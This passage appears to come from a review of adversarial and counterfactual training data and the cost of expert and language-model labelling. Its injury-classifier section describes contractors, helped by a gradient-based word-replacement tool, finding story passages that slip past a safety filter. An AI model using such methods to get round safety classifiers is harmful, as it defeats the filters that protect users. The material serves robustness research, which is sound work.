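The question-answering experiment included only one round of attacks on each model. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when collection continues for much longer. To make this affordable, they limited the NLI task to ten paragraphs from old books and to two classes, entailed and not entailed.

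The researchers had three separate groups each write 550 hypotheses per round for twenty rounds. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. At least three other people labelled every hypothesis, and the researchers kept it only if three out of three or four out of five agreed. This left 7,684 examples from the group without a model, 7,102 from the fixed-model group and 6,911 from the updated-model group. The training sets included examples that had failed to fool the model.

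Eight NLI researchers wrote 1,000 new test hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs, without a model to attack. Fifteen workers labelled each hypothesis, and Wallace and colleagues dropped 21 that too few workers had labelled correctly.

Training on ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but its accuracy then levelled off. After twenty rounds, the model trained on examples from the updated-model group was the most accurate, at 84.4%, while people scored 93.2%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The model trained on fixed-model data came in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. The comparisons use equal numbers of written hypotheses, although each adversarial hypothesis cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

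The updated-model group's examples were longer, more varied and grammatically more complex. Their labels were also harder to predict from the hypotheses alone: a model that saw nothing else classified 69.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% of the ordinary examples. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of varied, difficult examples is hard to learn from, while a large one covers more of the task.

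The advantage also carried over to a different model, ALBERT, but was smaller there. ALBERT reached 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with fixed-model data and 85.8% with updated-model data.

### Why the two experiments disagree

In the longer experiment, adversarial data overtook ordinary data even when the model was fixed. Updating the model increased the lead but wasn't necessary for it, so the fact that Kaushik and colleagues never updated their models doesn't by itself explain their different result. Stopping after fewer rounds doesn't explain it either, because twenty rounds against a fixed model amount to one long round.

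The training set of questions that fooled BERT had about three examples per passage, while Wallace and colleagues ended with about 700 per paragraph. In their experiment, training on ordinary data still gave better results after the writers had produced 220 hypotheses for each paragraph. Three questions per passage may therefore be too few for adversarial data to do better, though the tasks are too different to compare the counts directly.

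The test sets matter at least as much. Wallace and colleagues tested on new hypotheses about familiar paragraphs, whereas the twelve sets in the question-answering study came from other sources. Wallace and colleagues also tested their three final models on unfamiliar texts, using MNLI and a set of misleading examples called HANS, and all three did about as well as the model they started from. This is the best evidence on the disagreement because only the test changed. Neither experiment found that adversarial examples made a model generally better on unfamiliar text.

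Another difference is that Wallace and colleagues had the label of every example checked. They also kept the examples that hadn't fooled the model, and the question-answering results suggest that dropping such examples hurts performance. Nobody varied these two factors separately in the longer experiment, so it isn't known how much they contributed to its better result.

### The smallest edit that changes the class

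People can also write examples near the true class boundary instead of looking for the model's errors. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked workers to make negative film reviews positive, and positive ones negative, without unnecessary changes. Researchers call the results counterfactually augmented data. The original and the edited review lie on opposite sides of the true boundary, and both have correct labels. If a model gives them the same class, the edited review is an invariance-based adversarial example, which a search for changed predictions would not find.

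Kaushik and colleagues read every edited review themselves and rejected about 2%. Even so, "the smallest edit" wasn't well defined. When two people edited the same review, the words they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average.

The table compares two training sets of 3,400 reviews each. One contained only originals, and the other contained 1,700 originals and their edited versions. The linear classifier uses weighted word counts.

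| Test data | Linear, originals | Linear, with edits | BERT, originals | BERT, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1% | 83.7% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 54.3% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 74.7% | 77.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter messages | 61.2% | 66.5% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

Training on the edited reviews slightly reduced accuracy on the original kind of review but improved it on the three new sources. A linear classifier trained on the originals had learned that "romantic" suggests a positive review and "horror" a negative one. The editors left such words alone, so each word appeared equally often with both labels and no longer predicted either. This result is more encouraging than the question-answering one because the gains appeared on ordinary text from new sources.

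The benefit didn't extend to natural language inference (NLI). Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared a set of 8,300 original and edited examples with equally large samples of ordinary SNLI examples. RoBERTa did no better on MNLI when trained on the set with edits. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals did help, but so did adding the same number of ordinary examples. On sentences with an irrelevant negation added, the model trained with edits did worse even than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The set with edits was also less varied, with about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences against 60,200 in the ordinary samples. Huang and colleagues note that this is unsurprising, since the edits had to be minimal and so most of each edited sentence repeats the original.

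Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation for both results. Suppose a context describes two children eating pizza, and an editor makes a true hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The model learns from this pair that the verb matters. But "two" appears in both versions with opposite labels, so the model also learns to ignore it, as it learned to ignore "romantic". It may then miss the error when someone changes "two" to "three". Joshi and He proved that, in a simple linear model, training on edits to only some of the relevant features can lead to worse performance than training without edits.

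They then trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples with a single kind of edit. Compared with training on ordinary data, training on inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it on replaced words from 75.2% to 67.8% and on changed negations from 69.3% to 55.0%. Including more kinds of edit, while keeping the total number of examples constant, raised accuracy on MNLI. Film reviews may have done better because people can reverse a verdict in many ways and a long review usually needs several changes. No one has tested this explanation by comparing the two tasks directly.

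### A classifier for injuries in stories

Average accuracy may be the wrong measure when failures are rare but serious. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied a system that writes the next sentence of a story. They trained a classifier to block any continuation that introduced a new injury to a character. They chose injury as a simple stand-in for a catastrophic failure so that people without special training could recognise it.

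Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier rated as safe. A later version of the task gave them a tool that highlighted the words with the largest gradients and ranked suggested replacements by how much they lowered the injury score. People still wrote the attacks, but the tool added some of the gradient search used to make adversarial images. After each kind of attack, the researchers retrained the classifier with the new examples in place of an equal number of ordinary passages, so every training set had 166,210 examples.

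| | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Safe passages blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The final classifier was about twice as hard to fool, but contractors using the tool could still fool it in under half an hour. The remaining failures tended to be milder, though this impression rests on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. The worst of the ten for the original classifier described a character losing their only hand, while the worst for the final one only implied that a character's father had died. When the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves using other strategies, they found failures involving direct injuries that the contractors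 had missed.

Ziegler and colleagues found no loss of performance on ordinary passages, but they would have needed a far larger test set to learn whether training on adversarial examples made failures on those passages rarer. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a tenfold improvement might have gone unnoticed.

Writers were supposed to submit only passages that they believed contained an injury, but separate labellers found one in 46% of the first batch used for training and in 62% of the passages written with the tool. Using the writers' intended labels would therefore have added many errors to the training set.

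The contractors who labelled passages first had to match the researchers' answers on ten trial passages, and the researchers audited some of their later work. In the training data, most passages got a single label, and "unsure" counted as an injury. Two people labelled every test passage, and a more trusted auditor settled disagreements. The two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary passages and 10.2% of adversarial ones. This is partly because few ordinary passages involve any injury, which makes them easy to label, but it also fits the earlier concern that people become less reliable on the inputs a search selects.

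### When a language model writes the examples

Ziegler and colleagues also used GPT-3 to paraphrase the contractors' first batch, keeping only versions that the classifier rated as safe. This produced 12,514 training examples, more than eight times as many as the originals. They instructed GPT-3 to preserve any injury, but labellers found an injury in only 21% of the paraphrases, so people still had to check them.

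Training a language model to invent attacks worked less well. The researchers had no automatic source of correct labels, so they rewarded the model for writing passages on which two classifiers disagreed. Many of these were harmless passages that one classifier had wrongly blocked, rather than passages containing injuries that the other had missed. The examples also became repetitive.

Generating counterfactuals is easier, because the desired class is known in advance. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to change film reviews more than people had in their minimal edits. Training on the changed reviews improved sentiment classification on similar reviews and on text from other sources, and in some settings it worked better than training on the human edits. Larger changes bring more variety, which Joshi and He found lacking, but they also give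 the model more chances to miss the intended class.

People can label such examples instead of writing them. In *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024), participants labelled generated counterfactuals, and the researchers compared a model trained on real data alone with one also trained on the counterfactuals. The counterfactuals helped most when a participant had not yet labelled any real examples of a category, because they gave the model its first examples. Participants did not agree strongly about which emotions the texts expressed, so the researchers scored each model against the final labels of the person who had trained it. A good score therefore means the model had learned one person's categories, which another person might not share.

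## What do expert labels cost, and which can be automated?

People had to check the labels in nearly all the experiments that corrected them, and few of the studies report what this cost. One way to write the total is

$$C = F + N s + m k e + R t$$

F is the fixed cost of recruiting labellers and writing their instructions. The program runs N searches at a cost of s each and sends m of the inputs it finds to experts. It collects k labels per input at a cost of e per label, and retrains the model R times at a cost of t each time. If each search is a single gradient step, s is close to zero and the labels make up most of the total cost. Searches that use a verifier can cost as much as the labels.

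### How long the IADA loop took

Liu and Liu report that IADA took about 5 to 7 times as long as the other training methods on the two-dimensional task, about 20 times as long on MNIST and about 100 times as long on intention prediction. They call the comparison slightly unfair because IADA trained the network in Python but ran the verifier in Julia, and mixing languages distorts the timings.

On the two larger tasks, the verifier and the human labelling together took more than 85% of the time. If the verifier's searches and the labelling had taken no time, the ratios would have fallen to at most about 3 and 15. The combined figure doesn't separate expert time from computer time, which matters because an hour of expert time usually costs far more.

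The settings in the revised paper give an upper limit on the number of expert labels for the wrist data. The program apparently ran up to 5,000 searches every 500 epochs and sent the expert any input more than 0.01 from its root. That allows about 50,000 searches over 5,000 epochs. If a tenth of them had led to a question for the expert, at five seconds per answer, the labelling would have taken about seven hours.

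### A budget with invented numbers

In an invented example, a search produces 1,000 adversarial inputs, of which 300 are false adversaries, so the labels they inherited from their roots are wrong. An expert label costs \$5 and is always right. A distance rule sends the 400 inputs furthest from their roots to the expert, and 270 of these are false adversaries.

| Inputs the expert checks | Cost | Errors removed | Errors left | Cost per error removed |
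|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 chosen at random | \$2,000 | 120 | 180 | \$16.67 |
| 400 chosen by distance | \$2,000 | 270 | 30 | \$7.41 |
| The other 600 as well | \$3,000 more | 30 more | 0 | \$100 |

Removing one wrong label costs, on average, the price of a label divided by the share of checked labels that are wrong. That share is 67.5% among the distant inputs and 5% among the other 600. Checking those 600 makes sense only if removing one more wrong label is worth at least \$100, which might be true for a robot that works next to people.

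The distance rule fails when the perturbations that change the class are no larger than the ones that don't, which can happen when the roots are close to the true boundary. Distance can also be a poor measure of what changed, since a 2 cm move towards the parts tray may matter more than a 5 cm move upwards. In the worst case, distance is unrelated to the errors, and the rule does no better than random selection.

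In practice, nobody would know that 30 errors remained. The expert could label a random 100 of the 600 unchecked inputs for \$500 and would find about five errors. Finding five would be consistent with anywhere from about 10 to 68 errors among the 600, but a sample of this size would expose a rule that had failed badly.

### When the expert can be wrong

Suppose the expert gives the wrong label 10% of the time and there are only two classes. Expert labelling then reduces the number of wrong labels among the 400 distant inputs from 270 to 40, but increases it among the other 600 from 30 to 60. In that second group, the expert corrects 27 wrong labels but introduces 57 new errors. Paying for expert labels therefore makes the data worse wherever the inherited labels are already more accurate than the expert.

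The usual remedy is to ask several experts and take the majority. If each errs independently with probability p, a majority of three is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

If each expert errs independently with probability p = 0.1, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of five about 0.9%. Asking two experts and calling in a third only if they disagree, which happens 18% of the time, gives the same result as a majority of three. This needs an average of 2.18 labels per input instead of three, so the 400 inputs cost \$4,360 instead of \$6,000.

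Experts' errors on boundary inputs are unlikely to be independent. The search selects inputs with weak or conflicting evidence, and every expert sees the same evidence, often with the same training and instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers some evidence that different labellers find the same inputs difficult. It gave crowd workers the ten texts on which language models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Two randomly drawn worker labels were 14 percentage points more likely to differ for the texts on which the models agreed least.

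To see how shared errors affect a vote, suppose that each expert mislabels 10% of inputs. Suppose also that all the experts make the same mistake on 5% of inputs and err independently on the rest.

| Labels per input | Cost for 400 inputs | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if 5% of inputs mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$2,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | \$6,000 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
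| 5 | \$10,000 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

No number of votes brings the last column below 5%. Once extra votes stop helping, the money is better spent on different evidence, such as video of the whole bench, or on clearer instructions.

Experts can disagree without anyone making a mistake. If competent people read the same input differently and the model will meet such inputs in use, a soft label preserves that information. For example, a vote of three to two becomes 0.6 "reaching" and 0.4 "assembling". But a few votes measure ambiguity badly. If three experts each independently mislabel a clear input 10% of the time, their vote splits two to one 27% of the time. A soft label therefore needs more votes than a majority label, or a discussion that rules out simple mistakes.

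Dropping the input is better if the experts can't recognise it as any class, or if it shows something that will never occur. Neither remedy helps when the instructions are unclear. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that agreement on evaluative language was too low to train a classifier, whether people or language models gave the labels. The guidelines didn't specify whether implicit evaluations counted, and more votes would not have resolved that.

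### What experts charge

We can estimate the price of one expert judgement from recent studies in law, science and medicine. For *LexPilot* (2026), two experts with master's degrees in law decided whether each of 800 legal consultations was complete. The annotators for *MRMR* (2025) worked on questions from their own academic subjects. Licensed physicians with at least five years' experience judged medical answers for *ProMedical* (2026), and five medical experts checked health claims for *Decide less, communicate more* (2025).

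| Task | Time per item | Pay | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a legal consultation (*LexPilot*) | about 1 minute | \$15 an hour | \$0.28 |
| Validate an academic question (*MRMR*) | 4 minutes | \$7 an hour | \$0.47 |
| Annotate an academic question (*MRMR*) | 10 minutes | \$7 an hour | \$1.17 |
| Judge a medical instance (*ProMedical*) | not reported | \$4 per instance | \$4 |
| Check a medical claim (*Decide less, communicate more*) | about 20 minutes | \$22–35 an hour | \$7.33–11.67 |

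Hourly pay varies even more than this. Physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) earned \$200 an hour in the United States and \$125 elsewhere. Physician trainees in *MedPAIR* (2025) averaged 3.28 minutes per medical question, and *S-Chain* (2025) estimates 600 hours of physicians' time for 12,000 brain images, or three minutes per image. At \$200 an hour, three minutes of a physician's time costs \$10. The invented price of \$5 is therefore realistic for medicine and high for a quick legal check.

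Recruiting experts can take a lot of work even for a small dataset. Recruiting the five experts for *Decide less, communicate more* took four weeks, in which the researchers received 117 proposals and tested 19 candidates. The whole annotation study then cost only \$1,432.20.

People who write adversarial examples cost more than people who only label them. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) puts the cost of creating and validating one natural language inference example at about \$0.50 for SNLI and \$0.64 for MultiNLI, which are ordinary datasets, and about \$1.00 for the adversarial examples that Nie and colleagues collected. Adversarial examples cost more because many attempts fail to fool the model and people have to check the ones that seem to succeed.

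Kiela and colleagues expected the price of a confirmed error to rise as models improved. In Nie and colleagues' study, writers produced about 5.5 examples for every confirmed error in the first round and about 12 in the second. If each example took the same effort, the price more than doubled between the two rounds.

### Language models against experts

A language model is far cheaper than an expert. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labelling an example costs at most \$0.0025 with a model the researchers run themselves and about \$0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Having three crowd workers label an example cost £0.41.

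*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' labels with expert labels on 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. Asked for a direct answer, the best of the four non-reasoning models averaged 68.7% accuracy. Accuracy varied greatly even within law, where these four models scored 83.5% to 86.5% on one dataset and 43% to 47% on the other. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were significantly better in only one of four comparisons, and in that one on only two of the five datasets. Newer models have replaced all six, so the scores are out of date, but the spread between datasets is a good reason to test a labelling model on the task at hand.

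Labels from more recent models still differ from experts' labels on ambiguous material. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 to label why pupils had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. The labels included five kinds of failure and "not applicable", for excerpts with too little evidence. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

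Each model's κ with the final human labels was between 0.524 and 0.597, while the models' κ with one another was between 0.755 and 0.781. The models often agreed on an answer that people had rejected, and in particular tended to report a conceptual misunderstanding where people did not. A newer Gemini model at maximum reasoning effort did no better, with a κ of 0.594.

The two human raters also disagreed at first, on 29 excerpts (κ = 0.588), and needed about 90 minutes to settle them. The 71 undisputed labels presumably stood, so each rater must have matched the final labels more often than the two matched each other. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that a model is as good as one rater. Cohn and colleagues also chose many excerpts from categories that are hard to tell apart, so the sample represents boundary inputs fairly well but is a poor guide to average performance.

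Part of the trouble may be that the models rely on surface wording. When a language model judged whether answers to Polish medical exam questions were correct, its agreement with six medical experts was κ = 0.649. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that such judges relied more on overlap with the wording of a reference answer and often missed errors of context. That would be a serious weakness on adversarial text, where deleting one word can reverse the class while leaving nearly all the wording intact.

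None of these studies tested language models on perturbed wrist movements, so a model that does well on legal text may be no use on a list of sixty coordinates.

### When the labeller and the learner share errors

Language models voting on a label can make the same mistakes as each other, as experts can, and the problem may be worse for models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models get the same multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to pick the same wrong answer. The correlation was stronger between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. Paying for better models may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by voting.

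Suppose three models each label 80% of two-class inputs correctly, and all three give an input the same label. If their errors are independent, the label is right 98.5% of the time. If they always give the same answer, it is right only 80% of the time. If we consider these two cases equally likely before seeing the labels, the probability that the label is right is about 86%. *JABER* (2026) describes a method that jointly updates its estimates of whether a label is correct and whether the judges share a bias.

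Errors also pass from the labeller to the model it trains. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) describes a smaller network trained on a language model's labels to find names in text. When the network missed a name, the language model had also made an error there 78.9% of the time. The figure was 81.1% for names the network marked only partly and 55.1% for names it put in the wrong category.

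A learner trained on a language model's labels can pick up the model's mistakes. If the same model also labels the inputs found by a search for the learner's mistakes, its labels will match many of the mistakes the learner picked up from it. An expert should check at least some inputs on which the labeller and the learner agree, since a search for disagreements never finds them.

### Deciding which inputs a person sees

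A language model can reduce the cost of expert labelling by selecting which inputs the expert checks. In the invented budget, 600 inputs remain with 30 wrong labels, and an expert who is always right would charge \$3,000 to check them all. Suppose a language model first labels every input for \$0.36 each, and the expert checks only those where its label differs from the inherited one. If the model is right 85% of the time on both kinds of adversary, the expert checks about 111 inputs and removes about 25 errors. The total is about \$771, or \$30 per error removed, compared with \$100 if the expert checks everything. Using the model's labels without the expert would leave about 90 errors, three times the original number.

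The saving depends on how well the model recognises false adversaries, and it may do this worse than its average accuracy suggests. If it recognises only 30% of them because they still look like their roots, the cost per error rises to about \$77.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement among six language models to decide where experts should spend their time. If $p_c$ is the share of the n models that choose label c, the disagreement about a text is

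$$D=\frac{-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

The disagreement score is 0 if all six models agree, about 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if each gives a different label. Experts labelled some of the disputed cases and explained their reasons, and a language model used the explanations to rewrite the labelling instructions. With the new instructions, the models matched 64.9% of the experts' labels, compared with 57.8% with instructions that experts had spent six months revising. The explanations took only a few hours, but more than a third of the models' labels were still wrong.

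Accuracy fell as disagreement among the six models rose, so disagreement was a useful signal of errors, though it can't reveal an error that all six share. He et al. used models from different providers because their answers varied more.

A single model's confidence can serve the same purpose. In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use two uncertainty thresholds to assign each input to a fast language model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert. They report cutting costs by 78.51%, with a statistical guarantee on the share of wrong labels. The thresholds come from a calibration sample, and such guarantees usually require new inputs to resemble it. Each round of an adversarial loop attacks a different model, so thresholds from one round may not hold in the next.

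A model's high confidence in a label is not enough reason to leave it unchecked unless that confidence has been calibrated on the same task. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) set a modest target for one model. On the median task, labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 had to be at least 85% accurate and cover at least 15% of the items. These labels were not accurate enough to keep without a check, although confidence still ranked the items usefully on most tasks. Confidence is therefore safer for choosing which items a person checks first than for choosing which items to leave unchecked.

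The expert should not see the model's suggestion before answering. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites research in which annotators who saw a language model's labels tended to defer to those labels and felt more confident, but did not work faster.

### Using influence to choose which labels to check

Some wrong labels hardly affect the model, and an expert's time is better spent on those that do. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect of each training example without retraining. If g is the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, then removing that example from a set of n changes the weights by about

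$$\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g$$

and raises the loss on the example itself by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,g^\top H^{-1} g$$

A large value means that the model fits this label mainly because the label is in the training set, with little support from other examples.

Suppose a linear model has two weights and is trained on 100 examples. In 90 of them the first coordinate is 1 and the second is 0, and in the other ten the values are swapped. With half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian H has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal. If the prediction is off by 1 on one example from each group, the two examples have the same loss. But removing the example in the large group from training would raise its own loss by about 0.011, while removing the one in the small group would raise its own loss by about 0.1. An expert with time to check only one should check the example from the small group.

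Koh and Liang switched 10% of the labels between spam and not spam in a set of 4,147 emails. They then simulated an expert who checked the examples in order of influence and corrected any wrong label. Over 40 repeats, the simulated expert needed fewer checks to repair the dataset in this order than in order of loss or in random order.

The formula assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. On a small network that had not finished training, the predicted and actual effects of removing examples still correlated at 0.86. The spam test, however, used a simple linear classifier and labels switched at random.

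The method can fail when labels are copied. If all ten labels in the small group are wrong by the same amount, the model fits them perfectly, so g and their influence are both zero. The same could happen when a program makes ten inputs from one root and copies a wrong label to all of them. Checking one input from each root, whatever its influence, would guard against this.

*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) compared four other methods for finding wrong labels on images, text, tables and time series. All four did worse on errors that depended on the input, such as mistakes near a class boundary, than on errors spread evenly. Three of the methods found wrong labels fairly well, but models trained after the cleaning were not significantly better overall than models trained without it. The methods deleted the examples they flagged, which could make the trained models worse. On recordings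 of whale calls with no added errors, deletion cut the average F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, from 68.2 to between 34.3 and 53.0. An expert checking the flagged examples could have kept the correctly labelled ones in the training set.
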